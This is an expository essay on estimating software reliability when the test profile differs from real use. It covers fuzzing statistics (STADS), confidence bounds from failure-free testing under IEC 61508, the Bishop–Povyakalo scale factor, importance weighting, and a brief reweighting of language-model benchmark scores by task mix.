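In fuzzing (automatic testing with generated inputs), the test profile is itself a program, so the difference between testing and use is easy to see. Böhme's *STADS* ("software testing as species discovery") borrows its statistics from ecology. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest wants to know what share of the forest's insects belong to species not yet trapped. In *STADS*, each generated input is an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next generated input takes a new path. Böhme counts a crash on a known path as a separate species, so if nothing has crashed so far, the discovery probability is also an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input causes a detectable crash.

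Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to display images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a probability of about 7 in a million that the next input would reveal a new path. After 24 hours that probability was about 0.8 in a million, and after a week the fuzzer had still found no crash.

AFL generates inputs by randomly altering sample files, whereas people mostly open photographs. Suppose a camera writes an unusual field into every image, and AFL produces that field once in ten billion inputs. The code that handles the field adds almost nothing to the discovery probability, but the camera's owners run it every time they open a picture. *STADS* states that the estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, in the proportions it generates them. Ecologists have the same problem with light traps,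 which don't catch insects that aren't attracted to light. A fuzzer that drew its inputs from the operational profile would give an estimate that applied to users.

The framework's main hypothesis has the same limitation. Böhme proposes that the rare species already found contain almost all the available information about those still to be found, where "rare" means rare among the fuzzer's inputs. The 447 paths seen once provide information about other paths that AFL seldom takes, but not about how often a user would take them.

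Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose fuzzer is used in the security certification of medical devices. The rules did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company's researchers mostly relied on experience to decide when to stop. Böhme suggests using the discovery probability to set a threshold. A certificate could then state the risk that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided that the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. This condition is essential because an attacker who reads the code and constructs one damaging input is using a very different distribution, in which that input might have a probability close to 1.

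He also gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, its estimate of the remaining risk leaves out this vulnerability. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) therefore try to estimate how much of a program's code a fuzzer can reach at all. In 2018, Böhme listed two problems for future research: extending an estimate from the fuzzer's inputs to all possible inputs, and combining estimates from fuzzers that cover different parts of a program.

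Much of the later work deals with profile changes during the test campaign. AFL is a *greybox* fuzzer: it keeps any input that reaches new code and generates further inputs from it, so the probabilities pᵢ change as the campaign proceeds. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of known paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before the sixth hour, but then rose sharply and reached 5,392 by the end of the week. *STADS* argued that the bias caused by these changes fades as discoveries slow down. However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for *blackbox* fuzzers, which do not adapt, substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

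Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested newer estimators on eight widely used programs. Their main improvement is for inputs that reach many pieces of code at once. In their example, the hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. Dividing the number of pieces seen exactly once by the number of inputs then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one piece seen exactly once, which gives 3/100. In blackbox campaigns, this reduced the median error to a fifth of Good-Turing's.

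Both methods bound the chance of a bug by the chance of reaching new code, which can be a very loose bound. On four programs with real bugs, even the improved estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the measured chance that the next input would reveal a bug. Overestimates waste testing time but are safe. In greybox campaigns, however, one existing estimator of the chance of reaching new code was too low by a factor of more than 2,000 on average, while Lee and Böhme's own was too high by a factor of about 30. They still define residual risk as the probability that the next test input triggers an undiscovered bug, so all these errors are relative to the fuzzer's own behaviour and don't include the further error that arises when users' inputs differ from the fuzzer's.

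*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this kind of inference altogether. It argues that running a fuzzer for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability provides little or no evidence about how many remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both, but with fuzzing it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and the two samples would not be independent. These objections are weaker against *STADS* than against a count of vulnerabilities, because software can identify paths automatically and a blackbox fuzzer draws its inputs independently. Such a fuzzer can support a claim about the chance that its next input will reveal something new, but a claim about how many vulnerabilities are left, or how often users will encounter them, needs more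 evidence.

### Dependent tests

Good-Turing estimates can also be badly wrong even when the profile stays the same, if the tests depend on each other. Suppose a tester records one long session of 10,000 demands. The situation changes once every 100 demands on average, and each new situation is drawn at random from a million equally common ones. The session will include only about 100 different situations, so the true missing mass is about 0.9999. For a situation to appear exactly once, the situation has to change both just before and just after that demand, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 for any given demand. Over 10,000 demands, the tester should therefore expect to see about one situation exactly once, which gives a Good-Turing estimate of about 0.0001.

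This is a numerical version of an example in *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024). Hiding one result no longer imitates a new demand, because its neighbours in the recording are nearly always of the same type. *Just Wing It* instead hides a whole window of neighbouring results along with it, and checks whether the hidden result's type appears in what is left. The window has to be much longer than the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps before the state of the process stops depending on where it started. The estimator's mean squared error is proportional to the mixing time divided by the number of demands, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the example, the mixing time is between 50 and 200 steps, so the 10,000 recorded demands are equivalent to only about 50 to 200 independent ones. The corrected estimate describes the long-run behaviour of the process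 that the tester recorded, so it would still be wrong for the exporters if all the sessions came from domestic customers.

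## Experiments on how much profile errors matter

In the 1990s, several groups of engineers ran experiments to measure how much a wrong profile distorts a reliability estimate. Some found that profile errors hardly matter, while others found a clear effect. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) review these studies in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* and attribute the conflicting results to differences in the assessment models and in the software tested.

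### The sensitivity studies

The most reassuring figure comes from Musa, who in 1994 compared errors in the occurrence probabilities (the share of use a tester assigns to each operation) with the resulting errors in the estimated failure rate. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, the error in the failure rate was less than a fifth of the error in the probabilities in 99.4% of the configurations he studied. If both errors are percentages, which is the natural reading, a tester who set the occurrence probabilities 20% wrong would nearly always misjudge the failure rate by less than 4%.

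Most of the other studies examined *reliability-growth models*, which are formulas that testers fit to the times between failures as developers repair the faults. Testers use them to predict how often the program will fail in future. In an example that Strigini and Littlewood give from data Musa collected at Bell Labs, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 seconds of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. A wrong profile could make the predictions inaccurate, because it would change the times between failures and the order in which developers repair the faults.

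*Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy* (Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella, 1996) tested the models on a program whose faults were already known. The researchers could therefore measure the program's true reliability as testing went on, compare it with the models' estimates, and repeat the comparison for other profiles. Errors in the profile did not heavily affect the models' accuracy, but the size of the effect depended on how thoroughly the program had been tested. Silva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2010 for two models that also account for how much of the code the tests have run.

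In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego represented programs by randomly generated flow graphs, which are diagrams of the routes that execution can take. They introduced errors into the profile and computed estimates from four growth models. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. The 2020 review describes this relationship as linear, but that contradicts both Chen and colleagues' account and a companion study of two of the models, Chen, Garg and colleagues' *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*. In 2008, Cai and colleagues compared testing techniques under inaccurate profiles and also found that the inaccuracy affected the estimates.

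These experiments assume the true reliability is known. Pietrantuono and colleagues point out that an ordinary tester would discover the effect of a wrong profile only after the system had been in use for a long time.

### Why the results can all hold

Suppose a tester knows the failure probability θᵢ of every class of demand but uses a share p̂ᵢ for each class where the true share is pᵢ. The error in the estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then

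Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)θᵢ

The differences p̂ᵢ − pᵢ add up to zero, because each profile's shares add up to 1. Even a badly wrong profile therefore gives the right pfd if every class has the same failure probability. Otherwise, the error in the pfd is at most the total variation distance between the two profiles multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest θ.

The accounting program from the first section has failure probabilities ranging from 0.0001 for entering an invoice to 0.02 for converting currency. Suppose a tester overstates the share of currency conversions by 20% and reduces the other shares in proportion.

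| | Shopkeeper | Exporter |
|---|---|---|
| True share of currency conversions | 0.1% | 20% |
| Share the tester uses | 0.12% | 24% |
| True pfd | 0.000209 | 0.00435 |
| Estimated pfd | 0.000213 | 0.00513 |
| Error in the estimate | 2% | 18% |

The error shrinks by a factor of about ten in the shopkeeper's estimate, which fits Musa's finding, but hardly shrinks in the exporter's. Currency conversions cause about 10% of the shopkeeper's failures and 92% of the exporter's, so the same percentage error in conversions' share of use has very different effects. Experiments on each customer alone would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how much profile errors matter.

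In this formula, doubling every error in the shares doubles the error in the pfd, so the nonlinear growth that Chen and colleagues found must have another source, likely the flow graphs. If a program repeats a loop with probability 0.90 after each pass, it makes 10 passes on average. With a probability of 0.95 it makes 20, and with 0.99 it makes 100. A small error in this probability can therefore cause a large error in how often the program runs the code in the loop. The growth models may also add nonlinearity, because they fit curves to the failures rather than averaging them.

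The same formula may explain why the thoroughness of testing mattered to Pasquini and colleagues. If testers have tested every class heavily and developers have repaired the faults, all the θ's are low and the gap between them is small. Uneven testing leaves high failure probabilities in the neglected classes, so the estimate is wrong when users need those classes after all. Worst-case bounds behave similarly. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculates the effect for a program with two equally long branches. A shift in use leaves the bound unchanged if the test runs were split equally between the branches, but raises it 17-fold if one branch got 1% of the test runs and users then split their runs equally.

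Testers are also likely to make their largest percentage errors in the shares of rarely used functions. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, modelled three applications as Markov chains and calculated how much a change of profile could alter the use of each component. The largest possible percentage changes were in components that seldom run, which they note often handle exceptions and recovery. In a European Space Agency program for describing arrays of antennas, use of the least-used component could change by at most 81%, compared with 29% for the most-used.

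Those figures are upper limits, and the actual changes can be much smaller. In that example, the change of profile alters the least-used component's share of executions by less than a tenth, while another component's share changes by nearly a fifth. The shares of rarely used components can change by larger percentages, but a particular change of profile may barely affect them.

More recent measurements also vary from program to program. Pietrantuono and colleagues ran 500 tests on each of five web services, then changed the mix of requests by about 30%. For one service, the tests estimated a failure probability of 9.0%, but the true figure under the new mix was 3.9%. For another, the estimate was 18.8% and the true figure 18.2%. Their calculations assume that requests within each class keep their relative proportions, and they acknowledge that such assumptions are often made for convenience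 and may be wrong. If users also change what they ask for within a class, the failure probabilities of the classes (the θ's) change too, and correcting the classes' shares is not enough.

### Very small failure probabilities

Whether an error matters also depends on the pfd being claimed. A shift of 1 in 100,000 in the pfd is negligible for a claim of 1 in 1,000 but invalidates a claim of 1 in 1,000,000. An omission that looks minor can cause such a shift. For example, the tests might omit a kind of demand that makes up 1 in 10,000 demands in use and on which the system fails one time in ten.

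Strigini and Littlewood use this difference in scale to argue that testing can't support extremely small failure probabilities. Even if testers could complete the three million failure-free demands that a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 requires, they would not be equally confident that the demands were representative.

Getting that confidence would take about as much data as the tests themselves. Suppose the system always fails on one kind of demand. To show with 95% confidence that users produce it less than once in a million demands, the testers would need about three million recorded demands with no example of it. They would also have to know which kind to look for, and the records would still describe only past use.

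Musa's result doesn't remove this difficulty, because the percentage error in the estimate may not stay small at every level of reliability. If it did, a 20% error in the profile would be as harmless to a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000. But once developers have removed the frequent failures, the remaining ones may come mostly from demands that the testers thought negligible. The profile's share for such a demand could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and if that demand causes most of the failures, the estimated pfd will be wrong by nearly as much.

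The web services were far less reliable than that, with true failure probabilities between about 2% and 29% across the experiments, so they are poor evidence of how a profile error would affect a system that fails once in a million demands. Strigini and Littlewood still recommend statistical testing for highly critical systems, because it is the only way to be confident that a system is at least not badly unreliable.

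### Changing the task mix for language models

Language models fail often enough for differences between classes to show up in ordinary test sets. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a framework that Zhao later drew on. It sorts tasks into domains and subdomains and weights each one by its assumed share of use. It also uses results from one subdomain when estimating reliability for others in the same domain. The user states a range of beliefs about the model's reliability before seeing the data, and the framework returns a corresponding range of estimates.

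The experiments covered four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two sets of programming tasks and two sets of reading questions. The reading sets were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. To study sensitivity to the profile, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave RACE-H a weight of 10%, 51.7% or 90% within the reading domain. The table applies similar mixes directly to the scores.

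| Model | BoolQ score | RACE-H score | 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 50% each | 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88.3% | 85.9% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o's overall score falls by almost 29 percentage points between the two extreme mixes, while Sonnet 4.5's falls by less than five. The two models look nearly equal when most questions come from BoolQ, but Sonnet 4.5 is far ahead when most come from RACE-H. A buyer who saw only one of these averages could misjudge which model suits their work.

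These mixes, like those in the first section, are only illustrative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weight their main results by the number of questions in each data set. They do this to demonstrate the method and do not suggest it for real deployments.

GPT-4o's RACE-H score of 55% also needs some caution. It is 27 points below the score of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same developer, but the paper's text ranks GPT-4o higher on these questions. The paper does use 55% in its discussion of sensitivity, and the effect of the mix depends heavily on that score. If GPT-4o had scored 82%, as GPT-4o-mini did, changing the mix would have changed its overall score by only about seven points.

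Small differences in score matter more over a series of tasks. HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent and the scores in the table are exact, GPT-4o's chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly is 26% with the first mix and 0.5% with the last. Sonnet 4.5's chance falls from 33% to 19%.

Sonnet 4.5's overall score hardly changed with the mix of reading questions, but it changes much more with the share of programming tasks. The model averaged 87% on the two reading sets but only 47% on the two programming sets. Its overall score is therefore 83% if nine tasks in ten are reading questions and 51% if nine in ten are programming tasks, a drop of 32 points. The same change lowers GPT-4o's score by 23 points, from 70% to 47%.

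## Confidence bounds from failure-free tests under a different profile

The language models in the last section got many answers wrong, so their failure rates on each type of task could be reweighted for a new mix. A reactor protection system goes into service only after passing every test, so its observed failure rate is zero in every class of demand, and any weighted average of those rates is also zero. A change of profile therefore affects only the upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

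IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and software-based systems, describes the usual way to calculate this bound. For systems that respond to occasional demands, it sets five conditions, which Bishop and Povyakalo list:

1. The test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The test runs are independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
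3. An adequate mechanism detects any failures.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. No test fails.

A nuclear protection system can meet the last four conditions. It resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state, and the correct response to a simulated incident is to shut the reactor down. The fifth condition is partly policy. Littlewood and Wright calculate that 6,636 demands with one failure would support the same claim as 4,603 with none, but in their view a safety-critical system can't be licensed with a known fault.

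The first condition is the hardest to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the two distributions be identical, not merely similar. They also find the standard's guidance sparse and sometimes misleading. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes four of the standard's clauses. Two require the operational distribution, while the other two, for different cases, specify inputs spread uniformly over the input space and equal testing of each program property. A revision is close. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a standards catalogue entry, shows that voting on a new edition closed on 13 November 2026 and that the 2010 edition is still the published one.

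The best-known application is at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Engineers tested its software-based primary protection system on 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd claim of 1 in 1,000. The plant also has a secondary protection system that does not use a computer, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Sizewell B*. Littlewood and Wright, who describe an unnamed reactor with the same figures, give such a backup as the main reason for the modest target. They also write that the utility volunteered the tests and that licensing did not depend on them, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo describe the Sizewell B tests as part of a programme that the regulator required.

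May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that a simulator's inputs need to follow the operational distribution as well as be physically possible. Serious incidents at nuclear plants are rare, so engineers must estimate their frequencies from little data, and some of the estimates will be wrong.

### A bound for any profile

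Suppose the testers ran nᵢ tests of each class i, N tests in all, and none failed. Let θᵢ be the unknown probability that the system fails on a demand from class i, and pᵢ the share of that class in operation. If there are m classes, the chance of a campaign without failures was

(1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₘ)^nₘ

Bishop and Povyakalo consider every combination of θ's for which the chance of a failure-free campaign is at least α, say 5%. The highest operational pfd, p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₘθₘ, among these combinations is an upper bound with 95% confidence. The true pfd can exceed this bound only if the true θ's are not among the combinations considered, in which case the failure-free campaign had less than a 5% chance of happening.

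A computer can find the maximum for any particular campaign, but the exact problem has up to 2^m − 1 candidate solutions and no simple general formula. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace each factor (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ with e^(−nᵢθᵢ), which is never smaller. This lets in some extra combinations and excludes none, so it can only raise the bound. After taking logarithms, the condition on the θ's becomes

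n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + nₘθₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side works like a budget, of about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. Giving class i a failure probability of θᵢ uses up nᵢθᵢ of the budget and adds pᵢθᵢ to the pfd. Each unit of budget spent on class i therefore adds pᵢ/nᵢ. In the worst case, the whole budget goes to the class where this ratio is highest, which gives

bound = (largest pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

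A failure probability can't exceed 1, so a class with very few tests may reach that limit before the budget runs out. The rest of the budget then goes to the class with the next-highest ratio, and the formula overstates the result. This can't happen if the worst class had at least three tests for 95% confidence, or five for 99%.

The share of class i in testing is p̂ᵢ = nᵢ/N, so the formula can also be written as

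bound = (largest pᵢ/p̂ᵢ) × ln(1/α)/N

The last part, ln(1/α)/N, is the ordinary failure-free bound. A change of profile multiplies it by the largest density ratio of any class, which Bishop and Povyakalo call the scale factor S. S is the same at every confidence level. If the profiles match, S is 1. Otherwise some class must have become more common, because the shares in each profile add up to 1, so S is greater than 1 and the bound from this formula is worse.

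A high scale factor means that the testers have less evidence about demands that were rare in testing and will be common in use. It does not mean that the system will fail more often, since its pfd might be zero under both profiles.

### A class tested six times

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. If the operational profile matches the tests, the 95% bound on the pfd is 0.001. If the share of any class could be wrong by as much as 0.1, the worst case is an increase in class 3, which had only six tests. In the table, class 5's share falls by the same amount as class 3's rises.

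| Class | Tests | Share in testing | Share in operation | Density ratio | Tests that fit the new profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 | 6 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| **Total** | **3,000** | | | | **58.8** |

The scale factor is 51, so the formula gives a bound of 0.051. Solving the exact problem numerically gives 0.040. In that worst case, the system fails on 39% of class 3 demands and never in the other classes. Six class 3 demands would all succeed with probability 0.61⁶, or about 5%, so six passes can't rule this case out at this confidence level. The formula's bound is 27% higher because the exponential approximation, which is poor for so few tests, gives a class 3 failure probability of 50% instead of 39%.

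The other 2,994 tests do not affect the exact bound of 0.040, and neither would another 30,000 tests of class 5.

Bishop and Povyakalo also warn that if a class has an estimated share of one in a million, but its true share might be higher by 1 in 10,000, the bound could rise by two orders of magnitude. Like other small errors in a profile, this matters mainly for claims of a very low pfd. Three million failure-free tests, enough to support a pfd of one in a million, would include about three tests of this class. If the class were really a hundred times as common as expected, the formula would raise the bound to about 1 in 10,000. For a claim of 1 in 1,000, the same class could add at most about 1 in 10,000 to the pfd.

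### Extra tests for uncertain classes

Because the worst class determines the bound, testers can often improve the bound by adding relatively few tests of that class. Bishop and Povyakalo call this padding. If the share of a class might be higher than expected by Δp, the testers add N × Δp tests of it. In the example, they add 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 tests of class 3, for a total of 306. If class 3 then makes up 10.2% of demands, it has had as many tests as it would have in a 3,000-test campaign that matched the new profile.

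Once class 3 is dealt with, class 1 becomes the worst case, because its share might rise from 7.8% to 17.8%. The bound is then 0.178/234 × 3.0, or about 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table has 0.0022, but they describe an increase by a factor of 2.3, which matches the higher figure.) Running a tenth more tests therefore reduces the worst-case bound from 0.040 to a little more than twice the bound for an unchanged profile.

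To keep the original bound of 0.001, the testers have to add 300 tests to each of the five classes, increasing the total by 1,500, or 50%. The five shares can't all rise at once, but every class needs the extra tests because the testers don't know which share will rise. If the expected profile is right, the extra tests lower the bound only slightly, to about 0.0008.

A rule that requires less testing is to give every class a minimum number of tests. With 50 rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 or so that a pfd of 1 in 1,000 requires at 99% confidence. But five tests in 4,600 are enough only for a class that makes up no more than about 0.11% of demands. If its share reached 1%, the formula would multiply the bound by about nine.

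Testers need many more tests when they know very little about the profile. Suppose they can say only that none of 50 classes makes up more than 10% of demands. For the same target, they need 461 tests of each class, or about 23,000 in all. If they can't set any limit, they need the full 4,605 tests of each class, or about 230,000 in all.

Padding changes how many tests each class gets, but the tests within a class must still be random draws from that class's real demands. In slides on testing for nuclear safety, EDF Energy (2024) explains that tests whose parameters vary randomly without modelling operational use can give qualitative confidence in areas of concern, but can't be linked to a pfd figure.

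### Discarding tests

Testers could also discard surplus tests until the rest match the new profile. In the example, they would keep all six tests of class 3, which must make up 10.2% of the remaining tests. That leaves only about 59 of the 3,000 tests, as the last column of the table shows. The ordinary bound for 59 failure-free tests is about 0.05, close to the formula's result.

Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, developed a Bayesian estimate that testers can adjust when their assumptions about the inputs change. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the paper suggested discarding tests that did not conform to the new profile but gave no formal justification. The scale factor S formally justifies this for confidence bounds, since dividing the number of tests by S gives the number that remain relevant. Solving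 the exact problem is still better where practical. In the example, it gives 0.040 and avoids an approximation that works badly for six tests.

### Ehrenberger's formula

Ehrenberger, a German specialist in software testing, proposed a different confidence bound for a changed profile:

bound = ln(1/α) × (p₁²/n₁ + p₂²/n₂ + … + pₘ²/nₘ)

Bishop and Povyakalo report that this gives 0.002 in their example, far below the exact bound of 0.040. The 0.002 figure seems to leave out the factor ln(1/α). With that factor, the formula gives 0.006, which is still much too low.

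The sum in the formula is an average of the ratios pᵢ/nᵢ, weighted by the operational shares. Ehrenberger's bound thus divides the budget of possible failures among the classes in proportion to their use. But the test results don't show that failures are spread this way, and an average can hide one very high ratio. The average equals the maximum only if the ratio is the same for every class that occurs in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo accordingly find the formula valid only when those classes are tested in proportion to their use.

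Suppose the system fails on one in ten demands in class 3 and never elsewhere. Its pfd under the new profile is then 0.0102. All six tests of class 3 will succeed in 53% of campaigns, and in each of those Ehrenberger's formula will give a bound of 0.006. The bound will therefore be too low in 53% of campaigns, although its stated 95% confidence allows for at most 5%.

### Rescaling by code execution

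Listing classes of demand requires knowing how people or industrial plants use a system. Bishop's 2002 method instead compares how often each part of the program runs under the test and deployment profiles, which testers can measure by adding counters to the code.

The method starts from a different bound, which assumes that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the chance that it survives N tests and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)^N. This chance is low when λ is high, because the fault would probably have been found already, and also when λ is very low, because the fault is unlikely to cause the next failure. It is highest when λ = 1/(N + 1) and is always below 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. If the program started with F faults, its expected failure probability after N tests is therefore below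 F/(eN). With six faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.0002.

To adapt the bound to a new profile, Bishop assumes that each fault lies in one segment of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. He divides each segment's execution rate in operation by its rate in testing, then scales the bound by the average of these ratios, giving longer segments more weight.

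Bishop tried the method on a program that determines when to shut down a reactor. He ran it 10,000 times with each of three input distributions: values clustered in the middle of their range, values clustered at the extremes, and values spread evenly. Switching from mid-range values in testing to extreme values in use raised the bound by a factor of 346. Much of the program's logic checks for extreme values, and the mid-range tests seldom or never reached it. Six of the 140 segments that could run never ran in those tests. After tests with evenly spread values, switching to either of the other profiles raised the bound by at most 21%. Bishop also measured how often each of the program's 12 known faults caused failures. When he switched between mid-range and evenly spread values, the failure rates calculated from these measurements stayed within the rescaled bounds.

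Averaging is less safe when the faults lie in the segments whose use increases most. In *Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, Bishop applied the same idea to industrial control logic with six known faults. Random inputs in which every signal was equally likely to be on or off made poor tests, because some combinations of outputs rarely occurred. Bishop calculated the effect of switching to inputs that produced the outputs much more evenly. The average scale factor was 1,893, but the actual failure probability exceeded the bound based on it. A more pessimistic factor of 3,775, from the outputs whose frequency rose most, gave a bound that held. For the reverse switch, the pessimistic factor was only 1.3, and the failure probability fell by two orders of magnitude.

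Bishop and Povyakalo's formula also works with segments of code. In that case, nᵢ is the number of times segment i ran during testing, and pᵢ is the average number of times it runs per use of the program. Because the formula takes the largest ratio, it avoids the weakness of the average. It also has a stated confidence level and doesn't require an estimate of the number of faults. For programs that run continuously, hours of failure-free running replace the number of tests, and the formula bounds the failure rate per hour.

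### Changes within a class

Both kinds of rescaling can miss a change of profile. Bishop acknowledges that a segment may run equally often under two profiles and still fail more often under one, because its input values differ. For example, a line of code that divides by the difference between two temperatures might run once per demand under either profile, but it fails only if the temperatures are equal.

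Classes of demand have the same weakness. Suppose class 4 in the example consists of falls in pressure, and its 720 tests simulated 702 slow falls and 18 fast ones. In operation, the class still makes up 24% of demands, but a quarter of them are now fast falls. The scale factor calculated from the five classes is 1, so the bound stays at 0.001. If the testers had treated fast falls as a separate class, its share would have risen from 0.6% in testing to 6% in operation, giving a scale factor of 10 and a bound of about 0.01.

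Finer classes make it more plausible that the mix within each one stays the same, but they also leave fewer tests per class. Dividing each of the five classes into twenty would leave at least fourteen of class 3's subclasses with no tests. Engineers therefore have to decide before testing which differences between demands could affect the software, because a class that nobody has listed has no ratio in the formula.

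Such decisions can go wrong even when engineers ask the right question. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a moderately critical program did not depend on GPS. The program had no function that needed a location, and the developer had deliberately tried to avoid the dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Testers who relied on the developer's assurance would have had no reason to separate demands with a GPS signal from demands without one.

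## Reweighting test results to match deployment

When some tests have failed, testers can correct for a known change of profile without running new tests. Of the 10,000 domestic invoices in the invoice program's tests, suppose that exactly 100 were faint scans. The program misread all of these and 400 other invoices. A new customer with an old scanner will raise the share of faint scans from 1% to 20%. Faint scans will then be 20 times as common as in the tests, so the testers count each one as 20 tests. They count every other invoice as 0.8/0.99, or 0.808, of a test. The estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd) is

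(100 × 20 + 400 × 0.808)/10,000 = 0.232

This matches the earlier calculation, in which accuracy fell to about 77%. Statisticians call the method *importance weighting*, and each test's weight is its density ratio.

To see why it works, let p(x) be the probability of demand x in testing and p′(x) its probability in deployment. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The estimate is the total weight of the failed tests divided by the number of tests, N. Since each test produces demand x with probability p(x), it contributes on average

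Σ p(x) × [p′(x)/p(x)] × f(x) = Σ p′(x) × f(x)

The test probabilities cancel, leaving the deployment pfd. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*: over many repeated campaigns, its average would equal the true value.

Passed tests add nothing to the weighted sum of failures, so testers need density ratios (deployment over test) only for the demands that failed. But every demand that fails in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in the tests, because its ratio is otherwise infinite. The system must also respond to a given demand in the same way in testing and deployment.

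An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. The number of faint scans typically varies by about 10 between campaigns, and each one counts as 20 tests, so the estimate of 23% has a typical error of two percentage points. The testers can reduce this error to about 0.2 points by averaging the classes' failure rates, weighted by deployment share. This works well here because the tests include plenty of faint scans.

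### Oversampling dangerous classes

Testers can also create a mismatch on purpose by running extra tests where they expect failures, then correct for it by giving those tests less weight. As Zhao points out, the same tests can then be used both to find faults and to estimate reliability.

Strigini and Littlewood's example program fails only in a region that receives 1% of demands, and it fails on a tenth of those, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.001. If the region gets 100 of 1,000 tests instead of ten, each failure there has a weight of 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. Strigini and Littlewood calculate a 90% chance of between 6 and 15 failures, which would put the estimated pfd between 0.0006 and 0.0015. Testing in proportion to use would take 10,000 tests to include 100 from this region, ten times as many as with oversampling.

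The saving is much smaller if failures also occur elsewhere. Suppose the program fails on one in 1,000 of the other demands, so that about half of all failures come from outside the region. The estimate is most accurate when the number of tests in each class is proportional to p′ᵢ√(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)), where p′ᵢ is the class's share of use and θᵢ its failure probability. The region then gets about 87 of the 1,000 tests, and the saving is only 38%. If some tests cost more than others, the testers also divide by the square root of the cost. Strigini and Littlewood misstate this rule by omitting the square root over θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) and giving expensive classes more tests.

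The rule depends on the failure probabilities, which the testers are trying to estimate. If they wrongly suspect the region and give it 900 tests, the other 99% of demands get only 100. A single failure among those 100 has a weight of 9.9 and adds almost 0.01 to the estimated pfd. Strigini and Littlewood suggest that it may be best not to bias the profile when the developers expect very reliable software to pass every test. The scale factor from the previous section supports this advice. With no failures, giving the region 100 tests raises the upper bound on the pfd by 10%, but giving it 900 raises the bound almost tenfold.

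One way to limit the weights is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the operational profile itself. If a tenth of the tests come from that profile, every demand is at least a tenth as common in testing as in use, so no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a "defensive mixture" to certify that failures are rare.

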